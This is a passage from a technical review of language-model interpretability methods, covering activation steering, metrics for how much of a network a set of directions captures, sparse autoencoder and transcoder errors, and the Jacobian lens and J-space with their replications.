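Results for individual prompts vary a lot around these averages. A vector may strengthen a behaviour on most prompts, do nothing on some and weaken it on others. Tan and colleagues (2024) found that this variation depends heavily on the behaviour, and that they could not steer some behaviours at all. Braun looked for the cause of the variation by testing Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality.

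Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired training activations pointed in similar directions. If half of the pairs differ by (1, 2) and the other half by (1, −2), the average difference is (1, 0). Pushing activations along this average moves them partly in the right direction but misses most of what distinguishes the two kinds of response. Steering also worked better when the positive and negative examples were well separated along the direction. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* proposes this separation as a predictor of success. A researcher can compute both quantities before doing any steering.

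Yang and colleagues applied methods trained on English to prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. With most methods, the outputs expressed the concept about as strongly as before, but 11 of the 13 methods, which included prompting and fine-tuning, reduced relevance more than they had in English. Even in English, some weak pushes improved scores on unrelated tests, and pushing the opposite way removed the gain or turned it into a loss. The directions apparently included other concepts besides the intended one.

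The damage at high strength is more predictable. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, every increase in strength made the answers less relevant to the instruction, for all steering methods. At the earlier layers, too much strength also made the concept itself weaker again. A method can also do harm at its recommended strength. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested a method that steers only the tokens whose honesty reading is below a threshold. On Llama 3.3 70B, ordinary tokens also fell below the threshold, so the method steered text that had nothing wrong with it, and the MMLU score dropped by 16 points.

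### Whether the model uses the direction

Successful steering shows that later layers respond to a push along v. The model itself may use v to represent the concept, but several other explanations are also compatible with this result.

Many different directions can change behaviour in the same way. Adding a small push αv to the activation changes the output scores by approximately αJv, where the matrix J describes how the scores respond to the activation. If Jv₀ is zero for some other direction v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect, and we cannot tell from behaviour alone which of them the model uses. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) makes this argument and tests it on five traits in two models. Adding a random perpendicular vector to a steering vector made almost no difference to its effect. Vectors from two different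 extraction methods also had similar effects, although some pairs pointed in very different directions.

The experiments are less convincing than the algebra. In one case the two vectors were more than 120 degrees apart and still led to similar sentiment scores, but this would also happen if neither vector had much effect. Braun's results are better evidence because they cover many behaviours. Seven ways of writing the training prompts gave vectors that pointed in different directions but steered about equally well. So it is better to think of a steering vector as one of many that work than as the model's own direction for the concept.

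Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that in models that meet certain smoothness conditions, pushing an activation along a direction almost surely gives one that no prompt could produce. The number of possible prompts is finite, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space, and a push has essentially no chance of landing exactly on one of them. So steering a model into a behaviour does not show that a user could produce the same internal state with a prompt. But the proof only rules out exact matches and applies to even the smallest push, so it cannot show that steered activations are abnormal enough to matter.

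Steering in a straight line can fail when the model's representation is curved. On the circle of weekdays, for example, a straight push from Monday towards Thursday cuts across the middle, where no day lies. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports this kind of failure in a model that predicts numbers from a distribution whose mean it has to infer. Steering in a straight line from one mean to another gave predictions that did not fit any such distribution well, while steering along the curve of the model's own activations kept the predictions much closer to the target.

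An unusual activation can also change the output through parts of the network that are normally inactive. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls these parts "hidden pathways". *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows how they can mislead researchers who use activation patching, which replaces part of an activation with its value from another input.

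Suppose the first coordinate of an activation tracks a concept but no later layer reads it, while the second would affect the output but is 0 for every input. The activation is (0, 0) for one input and (2, 0) for another. Copying either coordinate alone from the second activation into the first doesn't change the output. But the readings along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) are 0 and about 1.41, and copying the 1.41 into the first activation turns (0, 0) into (1, 1). The output changes because the second coordinate is now 1. The model never uses the diagonal direction to carry the concept, but this result makes it look as if it does.

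Researchers disagree about how often this happens in practice. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four models to test whether interventions would activate them. The pathways were silent on all test prompts, so the models behaved as before. One task was to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". The researchers trained a direction so that copying the activation's value along it from another prompt would change the pronoun. For the types of pathway that made individual neurons leave their normal range, more than half of the effect came from the planted pathways in 81–100% of the successful cases. Checking whether the altered activations looked normal did not reveal these misleading successes, because they were often closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were.

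The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. Liu and Chen held later neurons within their normal ranges and checked whether the effect survived. In GPT-2 and the two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on activity outside those ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one grammar test, but for that test the researchers had barred the trained direction from the part of the activation most likely to matter. The check can miss unusual combinations of neurons that are each within their normal range. So hidden pathways are a real possibility, especially for directions trained to have an effect, but there is little evidence that they explain most successful interventions.

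The size of an effect can also mislead because the rest of the activation may have the opposite effect. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) studied a small Qwen model that judged film reviews as "great" or "terrible". Copying the reading along one trained direction from another review moved the answer three times as far as copying the entire final activation, even though the direction is only part of that activation. The paper proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. So if the whole moves the answer by 1 and the direction moves it by 3, the rest must move it by about −2.

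The direction had a large effect because its training rewarded large effects. When the researchers instead trained it to match the effect of the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared. A direction computed as a difference of means isn't trained this way, but the researcher chooses α and can make the push as strong as they like. The strength of a steering effect therefore doesn't measure how much of the model's ordinary computation uses the direction.

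## Measuring how much of a network a set of directions captures

To find out how much of a model a direction captures, researchers can measure its share of the activations' variance, of the model's predictive performance, or of an effect on behaviour. They can also count the dimensions or features involved. These measures can give completely different results for the same direction.

Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates with mean zero and variances of 99 and 1, and the model's output depends only on the second. The direction (0, 1) then accounts for 1% of the activation's variance but all of its effect on the output.

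### Variance explained

Let x be an activation, x̄ the average activation, and x̂ the reconstruction of x from a set of directions. Then

variance explained = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

where E is an average over many tokens and ‖·‖² is the squared length of a vector. The fraction on the right is the share of variance left unexplained. In the example, a reconstruction from the first coordinate alone explains 99% of the variance and loses everything the output depends on.

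GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, is close to this extreme. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) found that 2 of the 768 dimensions hold 90% of the variance after one of the model's early layers, but keeping only those two ruins its predictions. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) kept only 32 principal components of the final layer, with about 99% of the variance, and the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 29 to 269. In the same paper, pushing activations a fixed distance along the eight directions of highest variance changed the output only a fifth as much as pushing them the same distance along random directions.

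*Variance Is Not Importance* sums up the problem in a formula:

importance = variance × sensitivity

Sensitivity is how strongly the model's output responds to a change in activations along a direction. Principal components are chosen only by how much the activations vary, so they can miss a direction with little variation but a large effect per unit of change.

Much of the variance in some models comes from "massive activations", extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens, often the first token of the text. They help the model create attention sinks, which are positions that attract attention from other tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that a single direction held 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. Its reconstructions of Qwen-2.5-7B's activations explained 99.96% of the total variance but left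 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

If the dominant direction has a share w of the variance and the reconstruction gets it almost exactly right, then

share unexplained outside it / share unexplained overall ≈ 1 / (1 − w)

With w = 0.99, a reconstruction that misses 0.2% of the total variance misses 20% of everything else. For the Qwen model, the ratio was about 890.

The ratio therefore depends heavily on which tokens are counted. In Qwen Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders, the typical ratio was 99 when Delisle and Tan counted every token and about 1.03 when they left out the 0.8% with the most extreme activations. Several other public collections had ratios close to 1, partly because their developers had rescaled the activations.

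### Loss recovered

To find out whether a reconstruction keeps what the model needs, researchers can put it in place of the original activation and let the later layers run. They then measure the loss, which is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. The usual score is

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_reconstructed) / (L_ablated − L_original)

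L_ablated is the loss when a baseline replaces the activation. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, uses a vector of zeros as the baseline. In the two-coordinate example, the first coordinate recovers none of the loss and the second recovers all of it.

High scores are easy to get because setting a whole layer to zero raises the loss so much. If the original loss is 3, the loss with the layer set to zero is 11, and the loss with the reconstruction is 3.4, the score is 95%. But a loss increase of 0.4 means the model typically gives the actual next token about a third less probability than it originally did.

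The score also doesn't reflect how many directions the reconstruction used. The autoencoders in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) recovered 98.2–99.7% of the loss, but used roughly 1,000 to 2,000 features per token. A person could hardly use that many features to explain a prediction, even though the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions well.

A reconstruction can be closer to the original activation and still give a higher loss. *ScopeSAE* (2026) split the reconstruction error into the part along a few directions that affect the next-token prediction and the remainder. With four directions, adding the first part back to the reconstruction lowered the loss by 0.13, while adding back only the remainder raised it by 0.35. Adding back both restores the original activation, which should lower the loss, yet the separate effects sum to an increase of 0.22.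 The effect of each part therefore depends on whether the other is present, so neither accounts for a fixed share of the loss.

### Causal share

Loss recovered is an average over all kinds of text. Causal share concerns one behaviour, such as the model's preference for the right answer over a particular wrong one. If m measures this preference,

causal share = (m_original − m_part) / (m_original − m_whole)

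where m_part is the preference after the researcher alters the part of the activation under study, and m_whole is the preference after altering all of it. In the two-coordinate example, the causal shares are 0% and 100%.

The result depends on what the researcher replaces the original value with. The LessWrong post *an evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* gives the example of a component whose output is the same non-zero number for every input in a task. Setting that output to zero may ruin the model's performance, while replacing it with its value on another input changes nothing. In that case, the model needs the constant even though it carries no information about which input the model received.

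Causal shares need not add up to 100% either. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes three ways parts can combine, called AND, OR and ADDER gates. In an OR gate, either of two parts is enough to produce the answer. Removing one has no effect, which gives each part a share of 0%. But if the researcher removes both and then restores one, the answer comes back, which suggests a share of 100%. In an AND gate, the answer needs both parts, so removal gives each a share of 100% and restoration gives each 0%. The two tests agree only for ADDER gates, where the parts' effects add up, so the paper combines both tests.

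### Counting dimensions and features

Another way to describe coverage is to count how many directions are involved. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components, the participation ratio is

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The participation ratio is the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of the squared variances. It equals 1 when one direction has all the variance, and the full number of dimensions when they share it equally. Variances of 99 and 1 give 10,000 / 9,802, or about 1.02, even if the output depends only on the direction with variance 1. In GPT-2's final layer the ratio is about 1.4, although *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* concludes that the model's predictions depend on hundreds of the low-variance directions.

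Researchers can instead count the components needed to reproduce the output, but the count depends on how much of the output they want to reproduce. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) looked for the part of a network, at each size, that best approximates the whole. A small part, mostly in early layers, was enough to reproduce the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. The count is therefore much lower for the top prediction alone than for the whole distribution.

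### Spanning the space and combining a few directions

Any 4,096 linearly independent directions span a space of 4,096 dimensions, so every activation in that space is a weighted sum of them. Directions drawn at random are almost certainly linearly independent, so 4,096 of them would explain 100% of the variance and recover all of the loss, but they need not correspond to anything the model represents. A claim that a set of directions covers a model's activations therefore needs a limit on how many can be active at once.

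For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) span the plane. The activation (1, 2) is exactly −0.5 times the first plus 2.5 times the second. If only one direction may be active and its weight can't be negative, the best choice is 2.2 times the second, which gives (1.32, 1.76) and misses about 3% of the activation's squared length. Using only the first direction would miss 80%. Under this limit, the fraction captured depends on whether one of the directions points near the activation.

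The same issue arises for the Jacobian lens, which assigns a direction to every token in the vocabulary. There are more tokens than dimensions, so these directions may well span the whole space. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* therefore defines the J-space using sparse combinations of these directions with non-negative weights, and calls the exact limit on the number of directions in each combination somewhat arbitrary.

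### How a sparse autoencoder learns its directions

A sparse autoencoder learns a set of directions that works well under such a limit. It turns an activation x into a long list of feature strengths z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from them:

z = σ(W_enc(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Each column of the matrix W_dec is the direction of one feature. The matrix W_enc and the constants b and c determine how strongly each feature responds to the activation, and σ sets most of the responses to zero. In the TopK version, σ keeps only the k largest. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise

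‖x − x̂‖² + S(z)

where S(z) is a penalty for using many or strong features. TopK doesn't need the penalty because k already sets the limit. For GPT-2, Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders with 3,072 features for activations of 768 numbers and allowed 64 features per token. No one labels the features in advance. Researchers work out what a feature means afterwards, usually from the texts that activate it most.

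Across the models compared, such autoencoders left 12–33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. They did better than 64 principal components, so the learned directions have some advantage over a purely statistical choice.

Many different sets of features can satisfy the training objective, which rewards accurate reconstruction with few features. When Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on GPT-2 from different random starting points, about 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no close match in another run. These features mostly combined to rebuild the dominant direction, while their other parts cancelled out. Setting one to zero upset the cancellation and harmed the model. A feature can therefore have a large causal share because of how the autoencoder divides up the activation, even if the model has no corresponding concept.

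Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards largely solved this problem. In the affected models, the share of top-50 features that recurred in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

### The predictable part of the error

The error vector, x − x̂, is the part of the activation that the autoencoder leaves out. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied it in an influential early paper, *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They used about 247,000 activations from each of three models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained linear functions on part of the data to predict the error from the original activation, and tested them on the rest.

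The headline figures are that about half of the error vector, and over 90% of the variation in its size, were predictable in this way. Results for individual autoencoders ranged from 15% to 72% for the vector and from 70% to 95% for its size. The error is therefore far from random noise, and the autoencoders seem to consistently miss whole groups of directions.

Larger autoencoders made smaller errors, but mostly did poorly in the same contexts as smaller ones. At the middle layers, adding features without changing the number active at once had little effect on the size of the part of the error that a linear function could not predict.

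### The unexplained part of attribution graphs

Even a perfect reconstruction of the activations would not explain how one activation leads to the next. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for studying those steps, which was used for the trace of 36 + 59. The method replaces the MLP neurons with a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the MLPs' outputs instead of rebuilding its own input. A feature at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

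For a given prompt, the researchers then draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the predicted token, and its edges show the direct effect of one node on another. Since the features don't reproduce the MLP outputs exactly, the graph also has an error node at each layer and token for the difference. An error node can influence later nodes, but the graph doesn't show what determines the error node's own value.

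Two scores measure how much influence the error nodes have. The completeness score is the share of a node's incoming influence that does not come from error nodes, averaged over nodes and weighted by each node's influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes through paths that start at prompt tokens rather than error nodes.

The replacement score is usually much lower than the completeness score because losses to error nodes compound along a path. Suppose information passes from a prompt token through three features to the output, and the three features and the output each get 10% of their input from error nodes. The completeness score is 0.9, but the replacement score is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

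*CLT-Forge* (2026) reports scores for openly available transcoders on two small models. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders on a larger model, Qwen3-8B. They allowed a total of 360 active features per token across the layers, with no fixed number for each layer.

| Model | Source | Active features per token | MLP output left unexplained | Replacement | Completeness |
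|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An 18-layer test model | Ameisen and colleagues | 88 | 11.5% | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Ameisen and colleagues | 235 | 21.7% | – | – |
| GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B | *CLT-Forge* | – | 20–30% | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | Zhuo and colleagues | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the models, texts and numbers of features differ. Zhuo and colleagues also excluded tokens with extreme activations, almost all of which were the first token of a text, so these activations do not inflate their result.

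The average for Qwen3-8B combines layers with very different coverage. With 10 active features at every layer, the unexplained share was 5–12% in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Models do much of their more abstract processing in the middle layers, so the average probably overstates coverage of the computations that interest researchers most.

Reconstruction and graph scores can also rank methods differently. In the same study, an older type of transcoder left 32% of the MLP outputs unexplained, compared with 28% for one with a fixed number of features per layer. The older type still had the higher replacement score (0.589 against 0.577), probably because it used 452 active features per token instead of 360. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that the replacement score reaches its maximum of 1 if the researcher keeps all of the model's own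 MLP neurons. With 10 to 100 active units, one set of transcoders had a higher replacement score than individual neurons, but another set did not.

The completeness score can be high even when the transcoder misses something important. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) changed a single fact in a model's weights and kept using the transcoder trained on the original model. That transcoder could not represent the edit well, so the error nodes supplied the difference. On prompts about the edited fact, the replacement score typically fell by about 0.3, but the completeness score fell by only 0.06. Neither score changed much on prompts about related facts.

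Both scores also take the attention patterns as given. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that the model answers "B" because it attends to the correct option. The graph omits the interesting part, which is how the model recognised 1945 as correct. No error node marks this omission, so the omission does not lower either score.

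Ameisen and colleagues also replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model with transcoder features, without error nodes. The resulting model's top prediction matched the original's on only 50% of prompts. They had chosen prompts that the original model answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the rate on ordinary text would probably be higher. The result is still a useful caution against reading too much into a completeness score above 0.9, because in this test each layer's input includes the accumulated errors of earlier layers.

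### Concepts that lie on curves

All these measures treat a single direction as the natural unit, but some concepts, such as the days of the week, form curves or surfaces, which researchers call feature manifolds. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, 2026) found shapes similar to the weekday circle for ages, temperatures and colours in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Moving activations between points on these shapes changed the model's answers smoothly, so the model seems to use them.

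Suppose a model represents one concept as a circle. Two perpendicular directions explain all of the circle's variance if both can be active at once and their weights can be negative. If weights must be non-negative and only one direction can be active at a time, four evenly spaced directions leave 18% of the variance unexplained, eight leave 5% and 24 leave 0.6%. Each extra direction raises the coverage estimate, even though the circle still represents only one concept. If weights must be non-negative but two directions can be active at once, four directions reproduce the circle exactly.

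Real autoencoders seem to do something in between. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types and kept only those that explained over 85% of the variance. These autoencoders needed many more features to rebuild a curve than the number of dimensions it occupies. In the curve for calendar years, some features responded to the last digit, and so became active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Together, the features preserved the curve, but no single feature would have revealed it. An autoencoder can therefore explain much of the variance even when it has split a concept into pieces that are hard to recognise, and the number of features is a poor estimate of the number of concepts.

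Curves could also reduce coverage of other concepts by using up features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model an autoencoder that has to divide N features among the concepts in its data. They assume that the i-th most common concept occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the error on a curved concept falls as n^−β when it gets n features. If β is smaller than α, the number of concepts found grows only as

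N^((1+β)/(1+α))

so a growing majority of the features go to finer and finer pieces of common curves. In one simulation with a single curved concept, an autoencoder with 100 million features found only 3 million concepts.

It is unclear whether this happens in practice. When the researchers trained autoencoders on artificial shapes whose points also varied in distance from the centre, extra features soon stopped helping, and the problem disappeared. They don't know which kind of shape is more typical of language models.

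### Missing features or a different kind of computation

There are two main explanations for what the autoencoder misses. It may not have learned some ordinary features yet, because they are rare or because it is too small. Or some of the model's computation may not break down into a few active directions, in which case a larger autoencoder of the same kind would still miss it.

The steady improvement with size supports the first explanation. In Zhuo and colleagues' experiments, doubling the number of features reduced the unexplained share by about 11%, and doubling the number active at once reduced it by about 9%. Ameisen and colleagues also attribute part of the gap to dictionaries too small to have a feature for every concept the model represents.

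The part of the error that stayed constant in the 2024 study is the best evidence for the second. Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on each part of the error separately. The autoencoder trained on the linearly predictable part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the other. Its features also scored about 5 percentage points higher on interpretability. These results fit the idea that the unpredictable part contains fewer unlearned features, but the differences are small. The unpredictable part still affects the model's predictions, since it contributed to the increase in loss roughly in proportion to its size.

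Some of the error comes from the training method and fits neither explanation. At tokens with massive activations, the autoencoders that Delisle and Tan trained on three of their models used about 63 of their 64 active features to rebuild the dominant direction. With the same number of features, handling that direction separately cut the remaining error by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by at most 5% in the other models, so this problem can't be the main cause of the error in general.

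Current scaling results can't show whether the unexplained share would keep falling towards zero or level off as features are added. At the rate Zhuo and colleagues measured, halving the share would take about 76 times as many features. They tested only a fourfold range of feature counts, over which the share would fall from about 34% to 27%. A curve that continues towards zero and one that levels off at 10% can match at both ends of this range and differ by only about 0.1 percentage points in the middle.

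## The Jacobian lens and the share of activity tied to words

For each token in the vocabulary, the Jacobian lens gives the direction that would, on average, make the model more likely to produce that token, now or later in the text. Each direction therefore comes with a label, whereas researchers have to work out what a sparse autoencoder's directions mean after it has learned them. With these labels, researchers can ask how much of the model's activity lies along directions tied to words. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

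### From an activation to a list of words

Suppose a researcher changes the activation at layer ℓ and token position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer activation at the same position and, through attention, at later positions t′. If the change is small enough, the shift is proportional to it, and a matrix called the Jacobian, ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, describes the relationship. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final activation per unit of change in one number of the earlier activation.

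A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with the particular use it is making of the concept in that text. Gurnee and colleagues want only the general tendency, so they take an average:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The average E is over all positions t, all positions t′ from t onward, and 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each that resemble the model's training data. This gives one square matrix per layer. For Sonnet 4.5, the team stopped one layer short of the end because including the last layer sometimes made the word lists noisier.

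To read an activation h, the researcher multiplies it by this matrix and treats the result as if it were the final activation:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

Here norm is the rescaling the model applies before its output, W_U is the unembedding matrix, which gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Sorting the tokens by score gives a list of words. Each row of W_U J_ℓ, rescaled to length 1, is the direction for one token. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives a slightly more exact version, which also includes the weights the model learned for its final rescaling.

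Suppose activations have only two numbers, and the unembedding matrix uses the first as the score for "spider" and the second as the score for "ant". Suppose also that the later layers, on average, keep both numbers and add twice the second to the first. The lens's row for "spider" is then (1, 2), and its row for "ant" is (0, 1). With these rows, an activation of (0, 1) scores 2 for "spider" and 1 for "ant". Applying the unembedding matrix directly to the same activation would give 0 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", so "ant" would rank first.

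### Comparison with the logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, an older method, applies the unembedding matrix directly to a layer's activations, which amounts to assuming that J_ℓ is the identity. This assumption is reasonable near the end of the network, where activations already resemble the final one, but less so in earlier layers. Like the Jacobian lens, the tuned lens fits a map for each layer, but it trains that map to match the model's final output. It therefore learns to predict the output from early activations that correlate with it, whether or not the model has computed it yet.

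One of Gurnee and colleagues' prompts requires the model to identify Mars and then give its colour. With the Jacobian lens, the top words across the layers were "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" before about 58% of the network's depth, but also showed "Mars" and "red" in later layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the depth onwards.

The team also compared the methods on six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens ranked these steps higher than the other two methods did on all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. It was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. The team considers this an advantage because the aim is to find what the model is computing on the way to its output. Averaging over only ten texts was enough for the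 Jacobian lens to beat both alternatives.

### Why the J-space is not a linear subspace

Sparse non-negative combinations of the lens directions make up the J-space. For a limit of k directions, it contains every point of the form

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k, with every aᵢ ≥ 0

where the v's are any k of the token directions. Gurnee and colleagues usually set k to 25 or less.

Despite its name, the J-space is an enormous collection of cones, one for every choice of k tokens, rather than a linear subspace. With k = 1 and only two directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), it consists of two rays from the origin. It contains both of those points but not their sum, (1, 1), which needs two directions at once, or (−1, 0), which needs a negative weight. A linear subspace that contained the first two points would contain all four. Because the relevant directions differ from one activation to the next, no fixed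 matrix can project activations onto the J-space, as one can for a set of principal components.

Researchers therefore search for the directions again each time. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) describes a search called matching pursuit. The first step picks the token direction with the largest dot product with the activation and subtracts the best multiple of it. Each later step picks the direction that best matches the remainder, then recalculates the weights of all the directions picked so far, keeping them non-negative. After k steps, the weighted sum of these directions is the activation's J-space component. Gurnee and colleagues use a closely related procedure. Because the search picks one direction at a time and many token directions overlap, it can settle on a near-synonym or miss a better combination.

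### How much of an activation the J-space holds

A search through a whole vocabulary will find some directions close to any activation by chance. For a model the size of Llama 3 8B, the best 25 of 128,000 random directions would capture roughly 8% of an activation's squared length. Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared the token directions with an equally large set of random ones. They counted a token direction as active only while adding it improved the reconstruction by more than adding the next random direction did. The median number of active directions was about 25 in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5 and close to zero in the first third of the network.

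With that many directions, the J-space never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what the random set explained. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes this as less than a tenth of the model's overall activity and omits the comparison with the random set.

The share is similarly small for individual concepts. The team took the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" a concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space component of the resulting vector, built from 16 token directions, accounted for a median of 6–7% of its variance. For vectors representing an unspoken reasoning step, 25 directions accounted for about 10–15%. The team did not subtract a random baseline from these figures, so chance may explain part of them. The small component nevertheless produces most of the vector's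 effect on what the model reports.

Gurnee and colleagues also used sparse autoencoder features to examine coverage. They passed each feature's direction through the lens and checked whether the scores concentrated on a few tokens. After they excluded features that mainly trigger the next word, at most about 15% of the features passed. One that passed is active on phrases such as "strictly positive", and its top tokens are forms of the word "limit". Features that failed often handle bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

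The lens also leaves out much of the computation. In attribution graphs with lens directions as nodes, most of the influence on the output passed through remainder nodes, which serve as error nodes. In the graph for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the node for 21 got input from a node for 17 but none from the 4, so most of the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space.

### Twenty-five directions, but about six words

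Twenty-five active directions may not correspond to 25 separate concepts, as with autoencoder features. To estimate how many concepts can be active at once, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 words and applied the lens at every comma. They counted a listed word as present if it ranked among the top 25 lens words at any of the middle layers.

When the words in the list were unrelated, only about six of the words read so far were present at a time. That number stayed flat as the list went on, because older words dropped out. At a single layer, only one or two words were present.

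Lists from a single category gave a very different result. After the model had read only "shark", the lens words included "whale", "fish" and "ocean". Within a few items, they included nearly all 80 words in the category, even those the model had not yet read. The model was probably representing the category, which overlaps with the directions of all its members, rather than storing 80 separate items. When a list switched from animals to colours, a single colour word displaced most of the animals.

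According to Anthropic's summary, the J-space holds a few dozen concepts at a time. That fits the count of active directions, but the list experiment suggests a much lower number for unrelated ideas. The exact number depends on the rank cutoff, since a cutoff stricter than 25 would give fewer words.

### The middle layers

The lens gives useful word lists only between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth, according to Gurnee and colleagues. In this range, the lens scores concentrate on fewer words, and the top word tends to persist over neighbouring tokens. In earlier layers, the lists are mostly noise. In later layers, the lens mostly gives the token the model is about to produce.

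These measurements all come from the lens, so the boundary at 38% of the model's depth could reflect a failure of the lens in early layers. The team therefore ran a test that doesn't use it. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced the vector for a country's name with a mixture of the vectors for two countries, then measured where the resulting activation lay on the line between the activations for each country alone. In early layers, its position followed the proportions of the mixture. From about 38% of the depth, it lay close to one country or the other and switched abruptly as the proportions changed. The model's processing therefore changes at about this depth, but this doesn't show that earlier layers lack anything the model could put into words.

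A similar division appears in Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that handles images and text. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) compared the arrangement of the model's token directions across layers and found distinct groups of early and late layers, even with a lens computed from a single prompt. The pattern from 100 prompts closely matched the one from 1,000.

### Amplification and relay by later components

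Gurnee and colleagues take the term "global workspace" from a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when a shared workspace makes it available to many parts of the brain. If the J-space plays a similar role, many components of the network should respond to it.

To test this in the MLPs, the team fed single directions into the next layer's MLP and measured the length of its output relative to the typical length for random directions. This gain was close to 1 for token directions in the early layers, rose to about 10 in the middle band and fell again near the end. It stayed close to 1 in every layer for the directions that individual neurons in the preceding layer write to. A direction never occurs alone in a real activation, so the gain of 10 is only a rough guide to what happens on ordinary text.

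To find what relays the J-space between token positions, the team looked for attention heads that amplify token directions and preserve their identity. For example, such a head's output for "France" is closer to the direction for "France" than to those for other words. They called the top 1% of heads in the middle band "broadcast heads", most of which are in the first half of the band. As a control, the team rotated all the token directions together, which preserves the angles between them, and found no comparable heads for the rotated set.

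Next they set the output of the broadcast heads to zero. At the worst-affected layers, 67% of the top 25 lens words remained, compared with 86% when they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen heads. The model's most likely next token changed at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. The broadcast heads therefore matter more for the contents of the J-space than for the immediate output.

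Part of the amplification may result from how the lens chooses directions. It assigns each token the direction with the largest average effect on that token's score, and directions that later layers amplify tend to have large effects. The evidence from the broadcast heads is harder to explain this way, because a direction can have a large effect without any head preserving its identity.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes a broader objection in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective. Hoel argues that the whole case for a workspace depends on the J-space, which the team identified by its connection to speech in the first place. This is a serious problem for treating the J-space as a measure of consciousness. It matters less for the size estimates, because the definition doesn't determine how much variance the token directions explain.

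### Replications on open models

Anthropic released the code, which let outside researchers test the method quickly. Within days, Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of models, had added lenses for ten more models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families.

Anthropic also asked the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda for a public review, which it published alongside commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda finds the evidence for a working memory of intermediate results compelling and expects the lens to be a useful but limited tool. Nanda treats the J-space as an approximation to this working memory, since there is no reason to expect one concept per token. The review includes a replication of some of the findings on an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, with a lens computed from only 25 prompts.

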